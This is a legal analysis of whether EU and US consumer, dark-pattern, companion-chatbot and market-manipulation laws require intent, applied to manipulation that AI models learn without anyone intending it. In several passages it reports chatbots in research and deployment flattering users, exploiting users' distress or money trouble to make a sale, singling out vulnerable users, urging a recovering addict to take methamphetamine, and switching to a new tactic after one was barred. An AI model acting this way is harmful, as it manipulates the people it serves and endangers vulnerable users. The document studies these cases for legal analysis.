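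The court also ruled, without a trial, that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before it disclosed Prime's terms. It compared the order of the pages with the words of the statute and did not rely on Amazon's motives. It left a jury to decide whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers had consented and whether cancelling was simple. On the last question, the court treated Amazon's intent as evidence. An internal document described the goal of the cancellation process as retaining members who were trying to leave, and the court counted this among the reasons a jury might find that the process was not simple.

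The executives' liability did depend on what they knew. To hold a manager personally liable, the FTC must show that the manager took part in the unlawful practice or had authority to control it. It must also show that the manager knew of the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to their truth, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. It does not have to show intent to defraud. Two of the executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, had repeatedly received reports about customers' problems with Prime. They testified that they had not intended to violate ROSCA, but the district court gave this little weight and held that they would be liable if Amazon was. It left the third executive's liability for trial because he seemed less involved.

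Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial, according to the law firm Goodwin in *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). It agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty. Lindsay and Ghani paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years. The FTC estimated that unwanted sign-ups or delayed cancellations had affected 35 million people. Amazon maintained that it and its executives "have always followed the law", in a statement quoted in Smith's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025).

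Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Amazon had the knowledge required for the $1 billion penalty. The FTC could seek the other $1.5 billion, in refunds, without proving any knowledge. A company could therefore have faced the same refund claim if its software had produced the same pages on its own.

### The European Union's directive

The EU's main law in this area is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states apply through their own legislation. It covers what traders do to promote, sell or supply a product, so it can apply to a chatbot's conversations with customers as well as to advertising. An authority usually starts with the most specific prohibition and turns to the general one only if no other applies.

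| Provision | What it prohibits | What it requires about the trader's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, through Article 5(5) | Listed practices that are always unfair | Usually nothing, but a few entries mention intention, such as giving false information about the market to get consumers to buy on worse terms |
| Article 6 | False or deceptive information likely to change a consumer's decision about a product | Nothing |
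| Article 7 | Omitting, hiding or obscuring information that consumers need for such a decision | Nothing |
| Articles 8 and 9 | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs freedom of choice | Nothing in general, but one factor is whether the trader exploited a serious misfortune "of which the trader is aware" |
| Article 5(2) | Other practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort consumers' decisions materially | A failure to take reasonable care, much like negligence |

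The EU's Court of Justice has held that a company can break the rules on misleading conduct without intending to mislead or being careless. In *UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13, 2015), a Hungarian cable company told a customer who wanted to cancel that his last bill covered a month more than it did. As a result, he ended the contract too late and owed extra money. The consumer authority fined the company 25,000 forints, less than €100, and the company argued that it had made a single honest mistake. The court held that giving false information to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the mistake was unintentional.

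*CHS Tour Services* (C-435/11), from 2013, goes further, because the company had been careful. Team4 Travel, an Austrian agency, advertised that customers could book certain hotels for certain dates only through it. The hotels had promised this in their contracts, with penalties for breaking the promise, but had secretly given rooms to a competitor. The Austrian court asked whether an advertisement could be unfair when the advertiser had met the standard of professional diligence. The Court of Justice answered that a practice that meets the definition in Article 6 is unfair even if the advertiser was diligent.

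This would make it hard for an AI company to defend itself by pointing to its precautions. El and Zou had told their models to be truthful, much as Team4 had got promises from the hotels, but a European shop that published the model's claim about silicone would still have published false information about a product.

Pressure is harder for the law to address than falsehood. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, assistants with a hidden sales goal used customers' distress or money trouble to push it. Article 9's factor on exploiting a misfortune seems to describe this, but it applies only if the trader is aware of the misfortune, and perhaps nobody at the airline has read the conversation. A regulator could argue that the company is aware of whatever its assistant has been told. It could also rely on other Article 9 factors, such as persistence, or on the general prohibition in Article 5.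 When a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable and especially vulnerable group, Article 5(3) requires authorities to judge it by its effect on that group, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen that effect. The experiment in which a chatbot picked out the 2% of users it could exploit makes such an effect easier to foresee.

As in the United States, a trader's mental state matters more for the consequences of a practice than for whether it is unlawful. Under Article 11, national courts or authorities must be able to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. Article 13 leaves penalties largely to the member states, and in *UPC Magyarország* the court accepted that intent could be relevant to their size. Some countries require fault for certain remedies or penalties. In Germany, consumers can claim damages for an unfair practice only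 if the trader acted intentionally or negligently, and the same condition applies to fines for widespread violations.

### Actions against chatbot makers

Regulators have begun to apply consumer law to chatbots, but so far mostly to what companies say about them. In April 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed three investigations, into DeepSeek, Mistral and the maker of NOVA AI, which gives access to several chatbots. The investigations concerned "hallucinations", the false or misleading statements that language models sometimes produce. The companies agreed to place permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and to give clearer information before people sign up or pay. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, but acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. The authority did not find that any of the companies had broken the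 law.

Nobody wants a chatbot to hallucinate, so these cases show that an authority can act on harmful behaviour that no one intended. But the authority treated the problem as a lack of information, and a warning works better for errors than for manipulation. A user who reads that answers may be wrong can check a fact, but that warning would not reveal that an assistant is using the user's money trouble to sell a voucher. In the United States, the FTC also warned in its 1983 statement that routine disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message.

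In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots work, how the companies make money from engagement, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The agency used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. But a company that has described its tests and results to the FTC would find it harder to claim later that it did not know of a problem.

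Complaints from outside the government tend to allege deliberate design. In January 2025, three organisations asked the FTC to act against the maker of the companion chatbot Replika. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the organisations alleged fake testimonials and design choices that exploited users' vulnerabilities to sell upgrades. If those allegations are true, people at the company chose the tactics, so the case would not test how the law treats manipulation that a model learned by itself.

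Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use the lawsuit as a model and lawmakers to draw ideas from it about which chatbot behaviours to prohibit. State law could matter a great deal because states can seek penalties where the FTC cannot. Florida's statute on deceptive and unfair practices allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and it counts a violation as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company could therefore be penalized for manipulation that it should have foreseen, even if it did not intend it.

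### What a company risks without intent

The shop with the ticked warranty box could owe refunds under ROSCA, because treating a customer's failure to untick the box as acceptance seems to fit the definition of a negative option. If a court agreed, the shop would have to change the page and could have to repay customers who never noticed the warranty, even if the manager had never noticed it either. To impose a penalty, the court would also need evidence from which it could infer that the manager knew, such as a survey or an engineer's warning.

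The FTC has no specific rule against chatbots flattering or exploiting people, so a company whose chatbot has learned to do this is in a different position. The table compares the two positions under federal law, assuming the FTC can show the practice was deceptive or unfair.

| What the company knew | Order to stop | Refunds | Penalty for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour was unforeseen | Yes | Available if it broke a specific rule, otherwise unlikely | Unlikely |
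| The behaviour was foreseeable | Yes | Available if it broke a specific rule, otherwise possible after a final order | Possible if it broke a specific rule and the circumstances implied knowledge |
| The company knew and did nothing | Yes | Available if it broke a specific rule, otherwise likely only after a final order | Likely if it broke a specific rule, otherwise usually none |

The last row means that a company could know its chatbot was exploiting people and still owe no federal penalty, unless a rule or an earlier FTC order covered the practice. In the EU, by contrast, national authorities can often fine a company for a first violation, in some countries even if the company was careful.

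An American company may face a greater risk after its first case. Once it is subject to a final order, it can owe a penalty for each violation, regardless of what it knew. An optimizer can return to a forbidden tactic or switch to a new one, as the booking chatbot did. If the order covered both tactics, the company would have to pay for the second even if nobody there had noticed the change.

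## Do the rules on dark patterns and companion chatbots require intent?

Most of the rules that target dark patterns and companion chatbots do not require intent either. They are newer than general consumer law, and some state explicitly whether intent matters. Some depend on the effect of a design, others on what a chatbot writes or on the precautions its operator took. At least one requires an intentional aim, so it would cover almost no emergent manipulation.

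### Purpose or effect

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, covers dark patterns. It prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article does not mention intent. Recital 67, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the regulation, describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". A platform whose software produces a misleading page by accident is therefore in much the same position as one whose designers set out to mislead.

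In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly under this article. X let anyone pay for the blue tick that marks an account as "verified" without meaningfully checking who they were, and the Commission found that this deceived users. The finding concerned what the tick led people to believe, so X's reasons for selling it would not have changed the result.

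Article 25, however, covers only online platforms, services such as social networks and marketplaces that store what users post and spread it to the public. A shop that sells its own goods is not a platform, and a chatbot that talks to one person at a time may not be one either. The article also excludes any practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection regulation already covers. The directive is so broad that this removes most commercial dark patterns. For example, consumer law would apply instead to a marketplace that ticked the warranty box in advance. That law rarely requires intent, so the exclusion changes which authority acts more than what it has to prove. Goodwin (2025) points out that EU laws describe dark patterns with different verbs, including "coerce", "deceive" and "subvert", which creates confusion and a risk of parallel enforcement for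 companies.

California's privacy statute defines a dark pattern as a user interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of" subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Consent obtained through a dark pattern does not count. Under Regulation 7004, which implements the statute, an interface is a dark pattern if it has that effect. The company's intent is "not determinative" but is a factor. If the company did not intend the effect but knows about it and does not fix the interface, the interface may still be a dark pattern. Deliberate ignorance of the effect can also count against the company.

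The regulation covers only privacy choices, so it would not apply to the warranty. But suppose the shop's software also tests banners that ask visitors for permission to sell their data, and the winning banner hides the "decline" link in pale grey text. If the manager reads a report that most visitors never find the link and keeps the banner anyway, the regulation covers the case almost word for word. The outcome is less clear if nobody reads a report. The effect alone seems to be enough, but a court might ask why the regulation discusses knowledge and intent if neither is needed. A manager who switched off the reports to avoid learning the answer would be in a worse position than one who never thought of it. As in consumer law, intent also affects the penalty. The statute originally set a maximum fine of $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional.

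Texas chose a rule that does depend on purpose. The section on manipulation of human behaviour in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to" incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The chatbot that praised the pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work was encouraging a crime, but the people who trained it had no such aim. A developer who later read the conversation and left the chatbot running might also escape liability, because they would have known about the encouragement without aiming to cause it.

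### Can a company "design" something that a model generated?

Many of these rules use the word "design", which could reintroduce an intent requirement. "Designed to mislead" implies that somebody meant the interface to mislead, whereas an interface designed "in a way that" misleads, or "with the effect of" misleading, only has to have that result. The DSA and the California statute use the second kind of wording, so a company cannot avoid them simply by showing that its designers meant well.

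The case is harder if no one designed the page. Suppose the shop replaces its templates with a model that builds a new checkout page for every visitor. The model learns to tick the warranty box for people who scroll quickly, since they are less likely to notice it. Each page disappears when the visitor leaves, and no employee drew it, so the shop could argue that it designed only the model.

That argument would be weak for a platform under the DSA, because Article 25 also covers how a company organises and operates its interface. A company that runs a page-building model on its site is operating the interface, even if the model produced the layout. The California statute leaves slightly more room for the argument, since it uses only "designed or manipulated". But the company picked the model and the score and decided what the model could change, and a court could reasonably treat those choices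 as design. The regulation supports this reading, since it applies based on the interface's effect and does not require a person to have created that version of it.

A chatbot's reply is harder to fit under these rules than a web page is. The DSA defines an interface as any software, including a website or an app, so a chatbot has one. But recital 67 refers to the structure, design or functionalities of an interface, which seems to describe buttons and menus more than sentences. When the airline assistant tested by Jiang and colleagues cited a customer's tight finances as a reason to accept a voucher, the pressure came from its words, and its buttons and menus may have been fine.

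One answer is that a chatbot's conversation serves the same function as buttons, because the customer learns the options and picks one there. This is convincing for the voucher, where the assistant presents a choice that the company offers, but less so for the therapy chatbot that urged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine, because the addict was not making that choice through the interface. A legislator who wants to cover such replies would do better to mention them explicitly.

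### Addictive feeds

The European Commission's cases on addictive design depend less on the meaning of "design", because they concern separate duties in the DSA. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks from the design or functioning of their services, including their algorithms, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

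In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the DSA. According to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), the Commission thought that rewarding users with new videos through infinite scrolling could push them into "autopilot mode". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the DSA "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook. Their owner, Meta, must change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).

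People chose to build infinite scrolling, but a third preliminary finding, of 6 November, concerns something closer to emergent manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission thinks these "rabbit holes" can damage users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. By following what a lonely teenager watches, the algorithm can end up showing them hundreds of videos about loneliness, even if nobody at TikTok decided that it should.

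The November finding is about how TikTok assessed and reduced the risk, so the duty is closer to negligence than strict liability. A platform that looked hard for rabbit holes and took effective steps against them could comply even if some users still fell into one. All three findings are preliminary, and none appears to have led to a final decision by early December 2026.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

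On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, keeping the directive's contents and adding a chapter on digital practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok argued during the consultation that existing law already dealt with these harms.

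Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording comes from Article 25 of the DSA but that the new article would apply to every trader with an online interface, not only to platforms. It would therefore cover the shop with the warranty box. The word "likely" is also new, and means an authority could act on a probable effect, whereas a breach of the DSA requires actual deception or manipulation.

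Any breach of the new chapter would automatically count as unfair. This matters for unintended manipulation because the directive's current catch-all ban applies only to traders who fall short of professional diligence. An authority would presumably no longer have to show that the trader behind a manipulative interface had been careless. The proposal also contains a blacklist of dark patterns, which the Commission could extend without new legislation.

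Two other provisions could help the law reach optimizers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a "transactional decision". Authorities could then apply consumer law to a system that keeps people scrolling or chatting even if it sells them nothing. The proposal would also forbid any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. An optimizer that is barred from one tactic may switch to another, as the booking chatbot did. If a court read "conduct" to include such a switch, a trader could be liable for the new tactic even if the blacklist did not mention it.

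The rules on personalisation do require knowledge. Article 13 would restrict harmful personalised pricing only where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders would not have to process extra data to find out. The restriction would therefore not apply if a pricing system singled out vulnerable customers through a harmless-looking trait, as one chatbot did with users who liked red, and nobody at the company knew they were vulnerable.

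The Commission also wants to regulate addictive design by name. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that the term appears in the operative provisions of EU legislation for the first time in the proposed Digital Fairness Act and in the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's online safety. The Digital Fairness Act would require traders to let users switch off addictive features, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. That duty would apply whether or not the trader intended anyone to become addicted. The rules would take effect 12 months after the act enters into force, so they will not bind companies for some time.

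### New York's banned chatbot features

American states have gone further than the EU in regulating what a chatbot may say. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. The strictest law so far is New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

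The text of New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. Most of the definitions refer to what the chatbot produces "at any point" in an interaction. They include outputs that:

- suggest that the chatbot is human or experiences human emotions
- imply that it has a personal relationship with the user
- engage in flattery or sycophancy
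- encourage the user to keep conversations secret or avoid seeking help
- promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse

None of these definitions refers to the operator's intent. One feature is deceiving minors about the fact that the chatbot is a machine, but even then the chatbot's outputs need only have "the capacity or tendency to deceive". If a chatbot learned to flatter teenagers because they gave flattering replies a thumbs up, its operator could not defend itself by showing that its guidelines prohibited flattery, as OpenAI's did before the GPT-4o update. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and repayment of profits.

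The operator's knowledge matters only for the user's age, and even there it matters little. The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. But even without that knowledge, an operator may provide the listed features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor, so avoiding the question of age would not protect it.

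The law covers general-purpose assistants as well as products sold as companions. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting an earlier draft of the law, argued that children who start with homework and move on to personal topics tend to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. The law exempts chatbots that can discuss only customer service, so it might not cover an airline assistant that exploited a teenager's distress to sell a voucher.

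The word "design" also creates some uncertainty, because the law bans "design features" that generate the listed outputs, and an operator could argue that one odd reply is an accident and not a feature. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, notes that the law does not expressly require a repeated pattern, so it is unclear whether a single unexpected output would be enough. A court could draw the line at systematic behaviour, as Carroll and colleagues did, and count a tendency learned in training as a feature, but not a single stray compliment. The law would then still cover emergent manipulation, since behaviour that raises the score tends to recur.

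### Precautions, foreseeability and knowledge

Most other state laws on companion chatbots regulate the precautions that providers take. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws passed by September 2026, including a New York law from 2025. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add duties toward minors, which generally include "reasonable measures" to prevent sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that maximise engagement. Most of these duties apply when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

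California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the twelve. An operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human, which is a test of effect. Other duties depend on what the operator knows. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that an operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. SB 243 does not ban flattery. People who suffer an injury from a violation can sue without showing that the operator intended it.

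California added a stronger law, SB 1119, in September 2026. According to Brinsa, it generally requires risk assessments, independent audits and reasonable measures against harmful behaviours. An operator can defend itself by showing how it trained and tested the chatbot.

Under a reasonable-measures rule, the result would depend heavily on the facts. A company that had filtered its training data, as Williams and colleagues did, and had tested the finished model would have a respectable defence even if some manipulation got through. But a regulator could well decide that OpenAI acted unreasonably by not testing the GPT-4o update for sycophancy.

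Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The company's precautions matter less than whether the chatbot can still do harm despite them. This test becomes stricter as published research makes more behaviour foreseeable.

| What the law requires | Example | Position of a company that did not intend the manipulation |
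|---|---|---|
| No listed outputs to minors | New York's S9051B | Liable |
| Reasonable measures against harmful behaviour | California's SB 1119 and most of the twelve earlier laws | Liable if its precautions were inadequate |
| No foreseeable capability for harm | Connecticut's law | Liable if the capability was reasonably foreseeable |
| Specific duties toward known minors | Parts of California's SB 243 | Liable for breaking those duties if it knew the user's age |
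| No intentional aim to encourage harm or crime | Texas's AI statute | Not liable |

### How much praise is flattery?

The main objection to New York's approach is that it is unclear exactly what the law forbids. The law does not define flattery. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Brinsa repeats an example from the Forum, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be kind encouragement, or flattery that also implies a relationship.

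The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business group, raised similar worries about an earlier draft. The group warned that a chatbot tutor that said "I think you did a great job on that answer" might be expressing a banned personal opinion. It also objected that the bill imposed strict liability on conduct that deceived no one, since an operator could be liable even if its chatbot disclosed in every conversation that it was an AI. The legislature removed some of what the group opposed, including a ban on the words "I" and "me" and a right for individuals to sue, but kept the bans on flattery and personal opinions.

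Supporters can reply that a rule about outputs lets the attorney general compare a transcript with the list without finding out why an engineer chose a particular reward or what executives knew. This is an advantage when a model wrote the sentence and no person approved it. Requiring intent would not make "flattery" any clearer either, and it would give well-meaning operators a defence even when their chatbots did serious harm.

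The reply does not fully answer the objection, though. People often tell encouragement from flattery by asking what the speaker is after, and a rule that doesn't depend on motive needs another way to draw the line. The original New York State Senate bill offered one by covering only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". It would have excluded most praise for homework but still covered a chatbot that applauded a child's plan to stop eating, without requiring proof of what the operator wanted. The final law dropped that limit, so the attorney general, who can issue regulations under it, or the courts will have to decide how much praise the law allows.

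## Does the law of market manipulation require intent?

American law on market manipulation mostly requires intent, although recklessness is enough for some offences. In the European Union, regulators can fine traders for sending misleading signals to the market without proving intent, which is required mainly in criminal cases. Trading law relies on intent because an honest order can look exactly like a manipulative one.

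Suppose two traders each offer to sell 50 copper futures, which are contracts to deliver copper at an agreed price on a later date. Each cancels the offer half a second later. The first trader wanted to sell but changed her mind when the price jumped on another exchange. The second never wanted to sell. He hoped other traders would see the offer, conclude that copper was plentiful and lower their prices, so that he could buy five contracts cheaply. The two offers look the same in the exchange's records and have the same effect on anyone who reacts to them. The only difference is that the second trader intended from the start to cancel, which makes his offer spoofing.

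Consumer law can ban pre-ticked boxes because honest shops don't need them, but market rules could hardly ban cancelled orders, since traders routinely cancel orders for ordinary reasons.

### Shares and other securities

Two sections of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 cover the manipulation of securities in the United States. Section 9 lists specific kinds of manipulation, and Section 9(a)(2) forbids a series of transactions that creates active trading or moves the price "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". The trader must therefore intend to get others to buy or sell. Knowing that they will probably do so is not enough, but the trader need not intend to harm them.

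Other parts of section 9 require different mental states. The ban on "wash sales", in which a trader in effect sells shares to himself, requires the purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance. Another part covers false statements by people who are buying or selling a security. The speaker must have made the statement to get someone to trade, but need only have had "reasonable ground to believe" it was untrue, which is close to a negligence standard.

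Section 10(b) is broader. It prohibits using "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in breach of rules made by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main one being Rule 10b-5. Neither the section nor the rule mentions a mental state, but the Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that section 10(b) requires scienter. Investors had sued an accounting firm, alleging only that it had negligently failed to discover that the head of a brokerage was defrauding them. The Court relied partly on the word "manipulative", which in securities law refers to intentional conduct designed to deceive investors by artificially affecting prices.

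The wording helps explain why consumer law's ban on "deceptive" practices doesn't require proof of intent. A person uses a "device or contrivance" for a purpose, but a "practice" can mislead people by accident.

The Supreme Court left open in *Hochfelder* whether recklessness is enough. Most lower courts accept recklessness, but this mainly helps in cases against people who make false statements. When the alleged manipulation consists of trading, courts usually want proof that the trader meant to distort the price.

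### Futures and other derivatives

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. It has two general rules against manipulation. Rule 180.1, modelled on Rule 10b-5, makes it unlawful to use a manipulative scheme "intentionally or recklessly". Rule 180.2 prohibits manipulating a price, and a violation has four elements:

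1. The trader had the ability to influence market prices.
2. An artificial price existed.
3. The trader caused it.
4. The trader specifically intended to cause it.

Rule 180.2 is harder to enforce because it requires both specific intent and a result. Beville and Rahill (2025), in *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud*, explain that prosecutors often struggle to show that a price did not reflect legitimate supply and demand, especially if it moved only briefly, and look for other charges.

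*United States v. Phillips* (2025), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, shows what Rule 180.1 adds. Neil Phillips ran a British hedge fund that had paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any time before early January 2018. At about two in the morning on 26 December 2017, when trading was thin, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to keep selling dollars for rand. He said his aim was to "trade thru" 12.50. He sold $725 million in less than an hour and stopped as soon as the rate reached 12.499.

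Phillips made real trades with real money on an open market. The court observed that sometimes intent "is the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation". Because prosecutors relied on Rule 180.1, they did not have to prove that the exchange rate was artificial, but they did have to prove that Phillips intended to defraud. The trial judge told the jury that he must have made the trades in order to move the rate and defraud whoever was on the other side of the option, and that knowing the trades would move the rate was not enough.

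Phillips argued that he could be convicted only if deception was his sole purpose, and an expert had testified that he might also have wanted the rand as an investment. The appeals court disagreed, holding that a trader with two purposes can still be guilty if he would not have traded at the same time and in the same way without the intent to mislead. Phillips's lawyers at Hecker Fink (2026) later asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction, but they asked about the statute's reach, not his intent.

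The case also shows that the word "recklessly" may have little effect. Rule 180.1 covers recklessness, but a violation is a felony only if it is willful, so the jury had to find that Phillips knew he was breaking the law. Even in a civil case, recklessness is difficult to apply to genuine trades. If buying rand becomes a manipulative scheme only because of the buyer's purpose, it is hard to see how someone without that purpose could carry out the scheme recklessly. The word is probably more useful against careless falsehoods, such as an unchecked report about a harvest, than against trades.

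### Spoofing and two related offences

In 2010 Congress added three prohibitions to the Commodity Exchange Act in a single paragraph. The CFTC's guidance on them, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), interprets each as requiring a different mental state.

- **Violating bids and offers** means buying at more than the lowest price on offer, or selling at less than the highest price someone has bid. No intent is necessary, although the agency does not plan to pursue a single trade made purely by accident.
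- **Disrupting the close** means interfering with orderly trading in the period when an exchange sets its official price. The trader must be at least reckless, so negligence is not enough.
- **Spoofing** means making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before execution. Recklessness is not enough.

Trading firms and exchanges asked the CFTC to require an intent to manipulate for all three, arguing that nothing else would separate the prohibited conduct from legitimate trading. The agency refused because the statute contains no such requirement. Spoofing therefore requires only an intent to cancel. A single order can be enough, and prosecutors do not have to show that it moved the market. The agency adds that cancelling as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing, which protects the first copper trader.

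American trading law can evidently do without intent when the conduct is harmful enough in itself. One rule prohibits trading at a price worse than the best available, because according to the CFTC such trades damage the market's ability to discover prices, whatever the trader intended. But the rule does not apply where software automatically matches orders at the best price, so it rarely matters on a modern electronic exchange. Spoofing is a much greater concern there, and it has the strictest intent requirement of the three offences.

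### How prosecutors proved intent to cancel

Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the spoofing ban. Judge Ripple (2017) recounted in *USA v. Michael Coscia* that Coscia used two computer programs to trade futures for about ten weeks in 2011. In one sequence, the software offered five copper contracts for sale slightly above the market price, then placed much larger orders to buy at rising prices. Demand seemed to surge, and the five contracts sold. The software then did the reverse, placing large orders to sell, buying five contracts back at a lower price and cancelling the large orders. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's programs repeated it tens of thousands of times and earned him $1.4 million.

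Coscia argued that his orders were real because other traders could accept them at any time, and sometimes did. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders, who use software to trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders. So the prosecution needed evidence of what he intended when he placed the large orders.

The most direct evidence came from Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs and testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park built them to cancel the large orders if a short time had passed, someone had begun to fill one of them, or the small order had gone through. The second condition is particularly damaging because a trader who wants to sell 50 contracts is normally pleased when someone starts buying them.

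The trading records told the same story:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of large orders filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his own small orders |
| Share of large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Ripple held that no single piece of this evidence necessarily established spoofing, but that together it easily allowed a jury to find intent. He also explained why ordinary cancellations are different. A trader who places a "fill-or-kill" order, for example, wants it filled, even though it is canceled unless someone can fill it completely at once, whereas Coscia never wanted to trade on his large orders.

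Investigators had earlier asked Coscia why the software cancelled large orders that were at risk of being filled, and he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The answer did not help him, because he had commissioned the program. The same answer would be harder to dismiss if the software had learned the cancellation conditions itself. Coscia also told investigators he had noticed from watching the screen that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other, which is the kind of pattern an optimizer could find.

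The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he received three years in prison. In August 2025 the same appeals court upheld the use of fraud law against three former JPMorgan traders who had spoofed, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*. Prosecutors can therefore charge spoofers with fraud as well as spoofing, but both charges require intent.

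### Can motive alone make a trade manipulative?

A spoofed order is a kind of lie, because it shows a willingness to trade that the trader doesn't have. It is less obvious what is false about a purchase that someone makes and pays for. Two federal appeals courts answered this question differently within five weeks of each other in 2001.

The first case, *GFL Advantage Fund, Ltd. v. Colkitt*, decided by Judge Greenberg (2001), concerned short selling, in which an investor borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy replacements later at a lower price. GFL had lent Douglas Colkitt $13 million and could demand repayment in shares of two companies he had founded. The lower the share price, the more shares it would receive. Shortly before several of its demands, GFL sold the companies' shares short, and Colkitt accused it of driving the price down.

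The court rejected the accusation. Manipulation under section 10(b) requires both a purpose of artificially changing the price and deceptive conduct that puts inaccurate information into the market or creates a false impression of supply and demand. GFL had made lawful sales to real buyers. Short selling may signal to the market that a share is overpriced, but Greenberg noted that this is manipulation only if the information is untrue.

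In *Markowski v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a different court took the SEC's side. Michael Markowski's brokerage had sold shares in an Alaskan vodka producer to the public, then bought them at high prices for months to prop up the price. When the brokerage closed in January 1991, the shares lost about 75% of their value in a day. Markowski and his trader argued that real purchases could not be manipulation and that no manipulator would lose $1.4 million, as the firm had. The court replied that a manipulator can fail, and that the firm wanted to preserve confidence in its other shares. It upheld fines of $300,000 and $250,000 and a ban on working for the industry association's member firms.

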